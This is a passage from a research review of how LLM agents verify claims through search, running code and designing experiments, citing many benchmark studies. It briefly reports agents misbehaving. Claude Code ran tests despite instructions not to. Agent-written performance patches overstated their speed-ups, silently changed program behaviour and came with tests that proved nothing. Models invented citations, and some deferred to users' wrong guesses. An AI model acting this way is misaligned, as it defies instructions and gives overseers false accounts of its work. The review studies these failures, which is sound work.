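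One reason is that the models could find sources they could not read. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so they had to rely on whatever else they found. Fan and colleagues think Claude's citations may have held up better than GPT's because Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers.

Search did not help everywhere. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's error rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. These differences are small and may be noise.

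A poor query can also return nothing relevant, as ReAct's sometimes did, and a model can misread good evidence. When ChatGPT checked the claim that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States, it found evidence that a man in San Francisco had created the cookie, but still called the claim not entirely factual. Because of mistakes like this, Chern and colleagues' search-based checker was slightly less accurate on general-knowledge claims than ChatGPT working from memory (74% against 76%). GPT-4 read evidence better, but it also misjudged the claim that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, despite having enough evidence.

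### Searches that follow an existing guess

An agent that chooses its own queries can also steer the search towards what it already believes. To find out where this happens, Xiao and Yu (2026) built 1,000 small fictional worlds for *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. Each world had 19 to 29 short documents and a question with a known answer. Ten models could search the documents by keyword and choose which to open. Xiao and Yu recorded which documents appeared in the results, which ones the agent opened and its final answer.

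In one experiment, the user added a wrong guess to the question, naming a person but saying they weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. Accuracy fell by 42 to 44 points for the two GPT-5.6 models, by 34 for Qwen3-Next and by 15 to 22 for three others. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

The models that did worse failed at different stages:

- The GPT-5.6 models retrieved documents against the guess much less often, by 41 and 55.5 points.
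- Qwen3-Next mostly still retrieved these documents but opened them less often, by 32.5 points.
- Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually opened them and still answered wrongly more often. MiniMax appeared to follow the user's guess in 45% of the trials in which it had opened evidence against it.

Some of the retrieval effect may come from the search tool. A query that includes the guessed name will bring up documents containing that name, whether or not the agent wants to confirm the guess. The agents may also have been deferring to the user. When Xiao and Yu asked the agents to state their own guesses before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

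The order of results mattered too. Moving the document with the wrong answer above the one with the right answer increased wrong answers by 8 to 66 points in the nine models with a clear result. When the agents were given all the evidence in full instead of searching for it, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. The searching agents had little basis for choosing between conflicting documents, because they had only three tool calls and no sign of which document was reliable. Even so, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials in which it opened the right document, and in 43% of the trials in which it didn't.

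Failed searches can also keep an agent on an unproductive line of search. After ten unproductive searches, Qwen3-Next switched to a more productive line in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after ten equally long but neutral searches. Seven other models showed the same effect, but it was smaller, at 4 to 17 percentage points.

Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading answer had mixed results. Qwen3-Next opened such evidence more often, and its accuracy rose 23 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose 30 points, though it opened hardly any more of this evidence. MiniMax opened more of it, but its accuracy fell 10.5 points, so getting an agent to find more contrary evidence will not necessarily make it interpret that evidence well.

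### What a match with the record establishes

A lookup tests whether a claim agrees with a record, and the record can be incomplete or wrong. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a citation checker that searches a computer science index, then Google Scholar, then the wider web. It accepts a citation if the closest title it finds is more than 90% similar. They ran it on 2.2 million citations from 56,381 published papers, and it flagged 2,530 as unmatched. Sixteen people spent about a month checking these by hand and found only 739 invalid.

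About seven in ten of the failed lookups were false alarms. We should expect this from Bayes' rule, because invalid citations are very rare in published papers. Even if only a small share of valid citations fail to match, they will outnumber the invalid ones. A failed lookup is much stronger evidence against a citation that a model has written from memory. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for citations, between 14% and 95% were invented, depending on the model.

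Matches can also mislead. The 739 invalid citations were already in the published literature, and Xu and colleagues saw errors spreading from one paper to another. An agent that searched for one of these references could find it in several bibliographies and conclude that the work exists. Several matches are weak evidence if they all copy the same mistake, just as repeating a deterministic test gives an agent no new information. Someone may also have planted a false page.

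It can help an agent to trace a record's information to its source, for instance by opening the cited paper instead of counting the bibliographies that list it. But an agent can't use a search engine to find out whether a patch it just wrote works.

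## Running code: which errors execution catches

An agent that has written a patch can run it to see whether it works. A call to a function the agent invented fails at once, but other errors let the program run normally and give wrong answers.

### The repair loop

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from public Python projects. The agent receives a report and a copy of the code from before the fix. It typically inspects the relevant files, writes a patch, runs some tests and revises the patch if they fail. After it submits, the benchmark judges the patch by running tests that the agent can neither see nor change.

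*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2026) analysed 7,745 public traces from four agents running twelve models. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, from 2.0 times for GPT-5.2 in one scaffold to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in another. About 58% of the runs passed. Runs late in a trace passed more often than early ones, as expected if agents reproduce a bug before fixing it.

Agents that can run code don't always do so. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), models wrote programs that came with a demonstration script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the script in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% of trials and Gemini Flash in none.

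### Errors that stop the program

Willison describes running code as a form of fact checking that takes no extra work. An agent working in a loop can read any error message and correct the code without a person's help.

The same applies to the commands an agent uses along the way. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as hallucinated if at least one condition it requires, such as that a file exists, is false when the agent makes the call. In one example, an agent tried to import `DVC` from the `dvc` package. The package exists but contains nothing by that name, so the import would fail.

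Shan and colleagues examined 4,398 traces from SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, and confirmed that 9,595 of 120,801 calls, or about 8%, were hallucinated. Wrong file paths and working directories accounted for 43% of these, and missing packages or names for another 42%. At least one hallucinated call occurred in 46.6% of failed traces and 32.3% of successful ones. Part of the difference is due to length, since failed traces averaged about 30 calls and successful ones about 16. The share of calls that were hallucinated was 8.2% in failed traces and 6.2% in successful ones.

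The agent's editing tools rejected about half of the hallucinated calls, and the rest failed when they ran. Shan and colleagues could follow what the agent did next in 1,606 cases. In about 70% of these, it eventually ran a corrected command, after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). In the other 30.3%, it never retried, and the run continued for a median of 18 more steps before failing.

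StateMirror is a program that checks a command's conditions before the command runs. It flagged 79 of 475 runs by Qwen3.8, a much newer model than those in the original traces. Blocking the flawed commands and explaining the problem reduced the agent's time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8% on those 79 tasks. But the agent solved 48 of them both with and without the blocking. This suggests ordinary error messages were already enough for it to recover, and the earlier warning mainly saved time and tokens.

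An agent gets a useful error message only if the scaffold rejects the bad call. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, gave ten models prompts designed to induce invented tools and arguments. The models named nonexistent tools 34 times when they wrote their calls as free-form text, but only 3 times when the interface enforced a list of tools and their arguments. A scaffold that looks up each name before acting can reject all of these calls, but not a call to the wrong tool if that tool exists and the arguments fit.

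### Errors that run silently

Willison thinks the greater danger is mistakes that the compiler or interpreter doesn't catch. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one in a rate limiter, a component that blocks clients sending too many requests. An agent had changed the code to make it faster, and the project had accepted the change. The new version let a blocked client through when more than 1,024 clients were active, a number the agent's tests never reached.

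Numerical programs are especially prone to this, because a wrong number looks much like a right one. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) analyses 249 failed submissions in finite element analysis, which calculates quantities such as the stress in a structure by dividing it into a mesh of small pieces. The agent's tests passed in one case where its program gave wrong results on a distorted mesh, and in another where the program failed all six of the benchmark's checks. The agents had often tested only a few cases, with checks too general to verify the numbers.

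A test can catch such errors only if it includes a case the program gets wrong and specifies the correct result. The agent or someone else has to supply that result, because running the program shows only its actual output.

### Repairing bugs with and without execution

Lin and colleagues measured how much execution contributes to repair. They gave three coding agents 200 SWE-bench tasks, half from the Lite subset and half from the Verified subset, and varied only the agents' access to execution. They tested five levels of access, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

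At the lowest level of access, the prompt included an instruction not to run tests or project scripts, and the packages the project needed were missing. The middle levels allowed one test run, up to three, or unlimited runs with a reminder that each had a cost. At the highest level, the agent could run anything.

| Agent | Model | Tasks | Solved without execution | Solved with free execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
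| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13% | 14% |

Letting the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, execute code freely raised their success rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points. None of the six differences was statistically significant. Across all three agents, 547 of the 600 pairs of attempts had the same outcome with and without execution. Only the attempt with execution succeeded in 29 of the remaining pairs, and only the attempt without it succeeded in the other 24. Without execution, Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens and about half the time, while Codex saved much less.

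The gap is small partly because the commercial agents rarely needed to run code to find the bug. On the tasks they solved both with and without execution, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time even without it. They also made only one edit in 54–66% of attempts, so they often made no revision that a test result could have guided.

A strong model may also be able to predict a test's result. *Code as Agent Harness* describes a system called QualityFlow, in which a model works through a program step by step as the interpreter would and predicts whether the program will pass its tests. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, its predictions had precision and recall above 98%. An agent that can predict a result this well should expect to learn almost nothing from running the test. Models are unlikely to do the same for a large program with many dependencies.

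### What the repair experiment leaves open

The experiment measured whether patches worked, not whether the agents' statements about them were true. Two agents could fix the same number of bugs even if one knew much better which of its patches had worked. So the 1.25-point gap doesn't show whether execution helps prevent fabrication.

The experiment is also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Lin and colleagues tested whether each pair of success rates was equivalent to within 5 percentage points, and could establish this for only one of the six pairs. Claude Code also sometimes ran tests despite being told not to, and got a usable result about 0.4 times per task. When the experimenters blocked the test commands, it solved 63% of the Verified tasks, 4 percentage points fewer than with free execution.

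Even without project tests, the agents could read and search the whole project and run short calculations in a basic Python interpreter, so the comparison is between more and less experiment access.

Memory could also have narrowed the gap, since the bugs and their fixes were public and a model that remembers a fix has less need to test it. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Code produced the same patch with and without execution on 24% of tasks, and Codex on 1%. This makes word-for-word recall an unlikely explanation for most of the results, but a model can also remember the idea behind a fix. Lin and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data predates the Verified subset, but that subset was selected from bugs that were already public, so the training data could still have included their fixes. Qwen also solved so few tasks that we can infer little about stronger models from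 its results.

Newer models have since overtaken the commercial models too. Tests may help these newer models less because they reason better, or more because they write better tests.

### Whether agents' own tests help

Agents can run a project's existing tests or write new ones. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied the tests that six models wrote while attempting the 500 Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote a test file on only 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote one on 97.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most, 74.4%, and wrote one on 83.6%.

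Many of these files served more to inspect a program than to test it. On tasks that Opus 4.5 solved, its files contained an average of 20 statements that print a value and 5 assertions, which raise an error if a condition is false. Prints outnumbered assertions for all five models that wrote enough files to compare. After a print, the agent still has to judge whether the value is right, so an agent that has misunderstood the bug may accept a wrong value. Most assertions checked for one exact value, which helps only if the agent knows the correct one.

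Models differ in many ways besides testing, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompts. They asked two models to write new tests and told two others not to:

- GPT-5.2 began writing tests on 466 more tasks and solved 359 of the 500, exactly as before.
- Gemini 3 Pro began writing them on 184 more tasks and solved 5 fewer.
- Kimi K2 Thinking stopped writing them on 340 tasks and solved 13 fewer.
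- DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner stopped on 373 tasks and solved 9 fewer.

None of these changes was statistically significant. Kimi's result is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so discouraging tests may do some harm, though it cut Kimi's input tokens by 49%. GPT-5.2's total did not change, but it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. These differences could be due to chance, because each condition ran only once per task. All the agents could still run existing tests and short commands, so the experiment measured the effect of writing new test files, not of execution in general.

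### An agent's own tests and hidden tests

An agent's tests are most useful if they fail when the hidden tests would fail. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the agents' own tests often passed on tasks the agents failed. Claude Code ran tests after editing on 80 of the tasks it failed, and its tests passed at least once on 65 of them (81%). Codex ran tests after editing on 52 of the tasks it failed, and its tests passed at least once on all 52.

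Bayes' rule shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose, generously, that Claude Code's tests passed at least once on every task it solved. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.81, or about 1.23. Claude Code solved about 65% of tasks with free execution, so a pass should raise our confidence in its patch to only about 70%. For Codex, a pass should not raise our confidence at all. These counts include any pass after the first edit, even on an early version of the patch, so a pass on the final version may be better evidence.

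An agent's tests can miss errors in several ways. If the agent misreads the request, it may build the same misreading into both the code and the tests. It can also leave required behaviour untested. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an agent whose programs passed every hidden test. One program correctly tied certain records to the user, but the agent's tests never checked this. When the experimenters planted a fault that tied the records to the login session instead, all of the agent's tests still passed.

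Writing good checks is hard even when it is the only task. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four agents, including ones running GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, wrote checks from specifications. None produced faithful checks on more than 63% of the 291 tasks. Some checks rejected correct programs because they were stricter than the specification. Others missed violations, and usually still missed them when the experimenters supplied cases known to expose them.

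Undetected errors matter more on long projects, because later work depends on them. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten recent models sequences of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agents did not see the results. The agents completed 95% of individual requests and 51% of full sequences. A full sequence was scored only on its final code, so the agents had some chance to repair earlier mistakes. Small risks adding up would explain most of the drop, since twenty independent requests with a 95% success rate would all succeed only 36% of the time. But requests also failed about twice as often when the code they built on was already broken.

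The agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed, but Cuadron and Gupta found that passing those tests barely lowered the chance of an error. Reviewing the code did not help much either. When asked whether a finished implementation was correct, models were right 53% of the time.

In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when agents extended a single software feature in stages. The agent did not notice the error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage. It passed the tests for new behaviour in 22.6% of stages after a failure, compared with 70.2% after a success. Some features are harder than others, which would also produce runs of failures. Cuadron and Gupta controlled for difficulty by giving agents the same request on the original developers' code. The failure rate was still 9 to 19 percentage points higher on broken code.

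Even very limited feedback from the hidden tests helped. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed one attempt at a repair. The share of sequences completed rose from 51% to 59%. Unlike a pass on the agent's own tests, this feedback depended on whether the code met the request. However, the share of sequences in which the agent broke something that had been working also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

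### Tasks where execution helps more

Running code should help most when the answer is hard to work out by reading it. Speed is a good example, because it depends on how often each part of a program runs and on code hidden inside libraries. A profiler runs a program and measures where the time goes. In one case from *PerfAgent* (2026), an agent rewrote a text-replacement routine in C based on profiler results, which more than doubled its earlier speed-up, to 5.56 times. Another profile then showed that the new routine spent time measuring the length of each string. Removing that step raised the speed-up to 5.87 times.

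In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), Claude Code with a Qwen model got a positive score on 45.6% of tasks without a profiling tool and 58.5% with one. This was a single run on 65 tasks, and results on one of the systems got worse. Qi and colleagues cite a larger relative gain from Garg and colleagues (2025), whose agent's success rate on 81 performance bugs rose from 3% to 20% when it benchmarked its own fixes.

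Sometimes an agent needs to do more than run its program and read the output. *Fly-by-Code* (2026) tested agents that write programs for simulated flying robots that handle objects. Agents succeeded 31.7% of the time when they received only the final feedback from each attempt, and 48.3% when they received a record of the program's execution. Success rose to 75% when an agent could also write a second program to look at the scene from other angles and push on things to test its explanation of a failure.

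However, a benchmark has to measure the right thing. One of the rejected speed-ups that Qi and colleagues re-ran, a change to an add-on for the 3D graphics program Blender, made one benchmark 57 times slower. The profile offered to support the change had used the same version of the code for both the "before" and "after" measurements.

The researchers also re-ran 30 agent-written speed-ups that projects had accepted, choosing ones they could build and measure reliably. Eighteen met their standard for a real improvement, three improved by less than the agent had claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did in ways that the descriptions of those changes didn't mention.

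All 30 changes had come with new or altered tests. The tests could run on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of those they passed, so they could not have shown that the change made anything faster. Another agent-written test required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds, when the old version already took about 0.04 milliseconds. Willison advises programmers to see code fail before they fix it. An agent can do the same with a new test by running it on the old code first. If the test passes there, passing on the new code is no evidence that the patch did anything.

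## Choosing the test: how well language models design experiments

A test that passes on both the broken and the fixed code can't show that a patch works, and people choose similarly uninformative tests for their ideas. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other triples, hear whether each one fit, and announce their guess at the rule.

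### Tests that expect a "yes"

Wason's rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Suppose someone guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8-10-12, then 20-22-24. The answer is yes both times, but both rules predict a yes for any triple that fits the guess. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, and the answers give no reason to prefer one to the other. Trying 1-2-3 would separate them, because the guess predicts a no and Wason's rule predicts a yes.

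Only six participants got the rule right on their first announcement, though 21 eventually found it. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Failing to Falsify* that the six had tried an average of 1.79 triples that did not fit their own guess for every triple that did, compared with 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong.

Tests that expect a yes can still expose a guess that is too broad. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "even numbers going up by two", then 1-2-3 fits the guess but gets a no. These tests can't expose a guess that is merely too narrow. For example, an agent may think that a program crashes on large files containing images, when it actually crashes on all large files. Every large file with images will crash the program, as the agent expects, so the agent will only discover its mistake by testing a large file without images.

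### Language models on Wason's task

Jhaveri and colleagues turned the task into a game for language models. Each game starts with a triple that fits four different rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, the triple −9, 55, −71 contains only odd numbers, has its largest number in the middle, mixes positive and negative numbers, and includes a multiple of 3. In each of 45 rounds, the model states its current guess, proposes a triple and is told whether the triple follows the hidden rule. The researchers converted each guess into a short program to check whether the proposed triple fitted that guess.

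The study tested eight models, three of them both with and without written reasoning, for a total of eleven setups that played 80 games each. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven setups proposed more triples that fit their guess than triples that didn't. About 40% of Gemini's triples didn't fit its guess, compared with 12% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning.

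Success rates tended to be higher in setups where models more often ran tests meant to disprove their guesses. But reasoning probably didn't help mainly by encouraging such tests. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of tests meant to disprove a guess to tests that fit the guess fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen models showed the same pattern.

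The researchers then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. Think-in-Opposites prompts the model to pick a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. Dual-Goal labels each triple "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", and the model must state a rule for each label. A triple that fits the model's guess for DAX but is labeled MED disproves that guess and is also an example of MED.

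In the six setups with reasoning, average success across both remedies rose from 42% to 56%. In the five without reasoning, average success rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites and fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, improved only from 73% to 78%. The remedies may also work partly by means other than changing a model's ratio of tests, since Think-in-Opposites raised the success of QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, from 50% to 59% with almost no change in that ratio.

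Training can preserve some of this improvement without the prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models to imitate the tests the models had proposed under Think-in-Opposites. The models then did better at the number game with the ordinary prompt, and also at a game about which objects switch on a machine. Qwen3-8B solved 60% of a set of competition mathematics problems within five retries, up from 33% before training. The larger model's gains in mathematics were small enough to be due to chance.

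### A detector with 32 possible explanations

The number game has no fixed list of possible rules, so the value of each test is hard to measure. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) used a task with few enough explanations to count. The task has four objects, some of which are "nexioms" that can switch on a machine. Under the OR rule, any nexiom switches it on, while the AND rule requires all the nexioms to be on the machine together. There are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, which makes 32 hypotheses, or 5 bits of uncertainty. Five tests that each halved the list would leave one hypothesis.

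The AND rule is harder to discover than the OR rule. Suppose two of four objects are nexioms and a learner tests each object alone. Under the OR rule, each nexiom switches the machine on, so the four tests identify both. Under the AND rule, the machine stays off in all four tests, which leaves 11 possible sets of two or more nexioms.

Samiei and colleagues divided 306 adults into three equal groups. People in the active group chose their own tests and saw the results. Each person in the passive group watched the tests and results of one active participant. The rest proposed tests, but saw the results of an active participant's tests instead of their own. Half of each group had the AND rule, with these results:

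| Group (AND rule) | Found the exact objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose tests and saw their results | 69% | 82% |
| Watched another person's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but saw another person's results | 12% | 57% |

The passive group saw the same evidence as the active group, so better evidence overall does not explain why the active group did better. Samiei and colleagues suggest that choosing tests lets people address the hypotheses they are considering. They also conclude from the proposers' low score that planning tests doesn't help unless people see the results of those tests. That may be right, but getting results from someone else's tests could also have confused the proposers.

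Six language models then did the task, always choosing their own tests, in 24 trials per rule. The table shows how often they found both the objects and the rule, with the active group for comparison:

| Learner | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
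| DeepSeek-chat | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 was more accurate than the average adult and about as efficient, using an average of 10.4 tests in successful AND trials compared with 11.2 for people. Samiei and colleagues stress that the models fell short of the "top" humans under the AND rule, but the researchers chose those people for their perfect accuracy, so no model could have beaten them.

They also write that language models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests. Their experiment can't show this, because only the humans had passive groups. The weaker models often failed when they chose their own tests, but they might have done even worse with someone else's. A fair comparison would give each model a record of another run's tests and results.

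### Experiments on a budget

A model can fail at such a task because it chooses poor tests or because it misreads good ones. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated environment to separate these causes. Hidden equations link variables to an outcome, and the agent must find which variables affect the outcome directly and estimate the size of each effect. The variables have random names, so the agent can't guess the answer from background knowledge.

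The agent has a fixed budget. It can collect passive data, which uses little of the budget, or run an experiment, which uses more but lets it set some of the variables. For an experiment, it chooses which variables to set, two settings to compare and a sample size. The simulator then divides the sample at random between the two settings.

The main difficulty is telling direct causes from indirect ones. Suppose A affects the outcome only through B, where raising A by 1 raises B by 2, and raising B by 1 raises the outcome by 3. If an agent raises A by 1 and lets B vary, the outcome will rise by 6, and the agent could easily conclude that A is a direct cause. A controlled experiment, which changes A and holds the other variables fixed, would show no effect.

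Liu and colleagues set the default budget at five times the estimated cost of a competent strategy. This strategy screens the variables using passive data, then runs one controlled experiment on each likely candidate. To detect the smallest possible effect 80% of the time, each experiment needs about

n = 16σ²/δ²

samples per setting, where σ² is the variance of the noise and δ is the size of that effect. Halving the effect therefore quadruples the sample. A conventional statistical procedure that screened the variables and then tested every candidate found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials at the default budget, and in 60 of 300 at a fifth of it. The agents thus had enough money to solve the task.

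Thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, attempted the task in 3,802 episodes. Liu and colleagues traced each error about a variable to the evidence the agent had collected on it. The agent might never have tested the variable, or might have tested it without holding the others fixed or with too small a sample. It might also have left conflicting results unresolved or misread good evidence. The researchers attribute 94.5% of the errors to experiment design rather than the final inference.

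This percentage probably overstates the difference. An agent that never tests a variable has no experimental result to misread, so any weakness in interpretation stays hidden. The method also counts a variable as untested if the agent judged it from passive data alone, although a suitable regression on passive data can identify direct causes in this environment.

More direct evidence comes from 15 simulated environments in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given experimental results on every candidate. It found exactly the right causes in 14 of the 15 when the experiments were controlled, and in 9 when they were not. This suggests that Sonnet can usually interpret good evidence, but the comparison is small and uses only one model. Sonnet could also have run more experiments, so its failures with uncontrolled data are partly failures to recognize that the data were inadequate. In another 15 episodes,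 Sonnet was told the causal structure and only had to estimate the effects, but it still ran no controlled experiments.

Of six models that faced the same 15 environments, two ran about ten controlled experiments per episode and the other four ran at most one. Larger and more expensive models didn't reliably perform better. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, found exactly the right causes in 93% of episodes, more often than any of the larger "pro" models in the comparison. The two weakest models settled only 2% and 5% of the candidates by experiment but gave exactly the right answer in 13% and 33% of episodes, so most of those correct answers can't have been grounded in experiments.

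### More money, better tools or clearer instructions

Increasing the agent's budget 125-fold raised its share of exactly correct answers from 17% to 78%. But it ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes at the largest budget, and in none at smaller budgets. At the smallest budget, 90% of its errors concerned variables it had never tested. At the largest, none did, and 81% concerned variables it had tested without holding the others fixed, though this percentage is rough because only 16 errors remained.

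Basic statistical tools helped the agent even more than extra money did. With four of these tools and the smallest budget, it was right more often than with the largest budget and no tools, because the tools let it make better use of cheap passive data. Tools for checking a proposed causal structure made no difference.

Limiting how many samples the agent could buy at once also helped. Under a suitable limit, exactly correct answers rose from 21% to 64%, and the share of episodes with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%. The best limit was 7 samples, close to the 6.58 that a test needed. The limit in effect set the sample size for the agent and kept it from spending its money on a few oversized tests.

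Written instructions can also change how a model experiments. Liu and colleagues gave a five-step procedure to three models that never ran controlled experiments unprompted. The models then ran between 2.7 and 4.5 controlled experiments per episode and were exactly right in 87%, 73% and 40% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% without the procedure, and the researchers conclude that instructions can supply the behaviour but not the capability. Their results are more encouraging than that, because two other models that ran controlled experiments unprompted reached only 60% and 53%, less than two of the three models that followed the procedure.

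### Agents against a simple algorithm

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) also compares agents with a conventional method. The agent must recover a whole causal graph, meaning every arrow from a cause to its direct effect, among four to seven variables. It receives a small table of passive data and can make a limited number of interventions, each of which sets one variable.

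The conventional method starts with the PC algorithm, which uses statistical tests of independence to find which variables are linked and which way some of the arrows between them point. It then sets the variable with the most undecided links to three units above its average. If a linked variable's average shifts by more than 0.5, the method draws the arrow towards that variable, and otherwise it draws the arrow the other way. It repeats this until it runs out of undecided links or interventions.

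Deb and colleagues scored the graphs by F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed arrows that are right) with recall (the share of true arrows found):

| Method, with interventions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC and the simple intervention rule | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| Random graphs | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

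The algorithm proposed few arrows and was usually right about them. About two-thirds of the models' arrows were wrong, and GPT-5.4 did no better than random guessing. But Sonnet beat the algorithm at the two levels with the least data, where the algorithm's statistical tests are least reliable.

Interventions seem to have helped Sonnet little. It scored 36.1% with only the passive data, and it did better without interventions at five of the six difficulty levels. With only eight graphs per level, this doesn't prove that interventions harmed it. The algorithm's score rose from 13.6% to 42.7% with interventions, partly because it leaves many arrows undecided without them.

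Unlike in Liu and colleagues' results, statistical tools did not help here. With them, Sonnet scored 28.0%, and both models tended to run more calculations and fewer interventions. Neither model could write and run its own code, so a coding agent that can call the PC algorithm might do much better. The high score for random graphs also makes small differences hard to interpret, and both models are well behind current models.

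Meaningless variable names keep these tasks fair but also prevent agents from using background knowledge as a scientist would. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) contains six tasks built from published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. An agent chooses batches of designs to measure under a limited budget. To succeed, it must find promising designs and deliver a model that ranks unseen ones well. The best of ten agent setups succeeded in 72% of its trials, but the ten together solved the hardest task in only 5 of 30 trials. Some agents ranked designs accurately but measured too few promising ones, while others measured enough promising designs but ranked unseen ones poorly.

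### Letting a calculation choose the test

One remedy is to divide the work. The language model proposes possible explanations, and a calculation chooses the test that should best separate them. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, applied this to the game of 20 Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden person or thing by asking yes-or-no questions. On each turn, their system does the following:

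1. The model lists possible answers. The system asks the model to check each one against all the replies so far, discards any that conflict, and treats the rest as equally likely.
2. The model proposes a varied set of questions.
3. For each question and each possible answer, the model gives the probability of a yes. The system uses these probabilities to calculate the expected information gain.
4. The system asks the question with the highest gain.
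5. It adds the reply to the record and starts again.

In their illustration, the player already knows that the person is male and was born in the 20th century. "Is this person European?" divides the remaining candidates almost evenly, and knowing who the person was would nearly settle the reply, so the expected gain is 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. The reply to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is nearly as uncertain, but it would stay uncertain even if the player knew who the person was, so the expected gain is only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits.

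The method raised success by 37.4 percentage points on average over simply prompting a model for its next question. Choudhury and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the results for GPT-4o, averaged over 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things:

| How GPT-4o's questions were chosen | Success |
|---|---|
| The model wrote the next question | 41% |
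| The model reasoned in writing, then wrote the question | 58% |
| The model picked from the system's list of questions | 54% |
| Calculation, but without discarding answers that conflicted with replies | 32% |
| Calculation, but ignoring whether the reply would be clear | 67% |
| Full method | 81% |

GPT-4o could propose good questions but was poor at picking the best one. The calculation also depended on a sound list of possible answers. Without the filtering step, GPT-4o did worse than with no calculation. The gains were smaller when the task was to learn a user's taste in films, where the possible answers are much vaguer. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better questions unaided.

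BED-LLM still takes its probabilities from the language model. Murphy's Model Discovery Agent instead gets them by fitting equations to data. In its chemistry tests, the system must find the law that relates the speed of a simulated reaction to seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity. It starts with three measurements, nine standard laws and up to twelve more that a language model proposes. A conventional program fits each law's constants and gives more weight to laws that fit well with few constants. It then measures the reaction under the condition a that maximises

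V(a) = Σ p(m) [μ(m, a) − μ̄(a)]²

Here p(m) is the weight of law m, μ(m, a) is the speed that law predicts, μ̄(a) is the weighted average prediction, and the sum runs over all the laws. If two equally weighted laws predict speeds of 4 and 6 under one condition, V is 1. If both predict 5 under another, V is 0 and measuring there can't separate them. V is simpler to calculate than expected information gain, but it doesn't account for differences in measurement noise between conditions. After each measurement, the program refits the laws and requests new ones if necessary.

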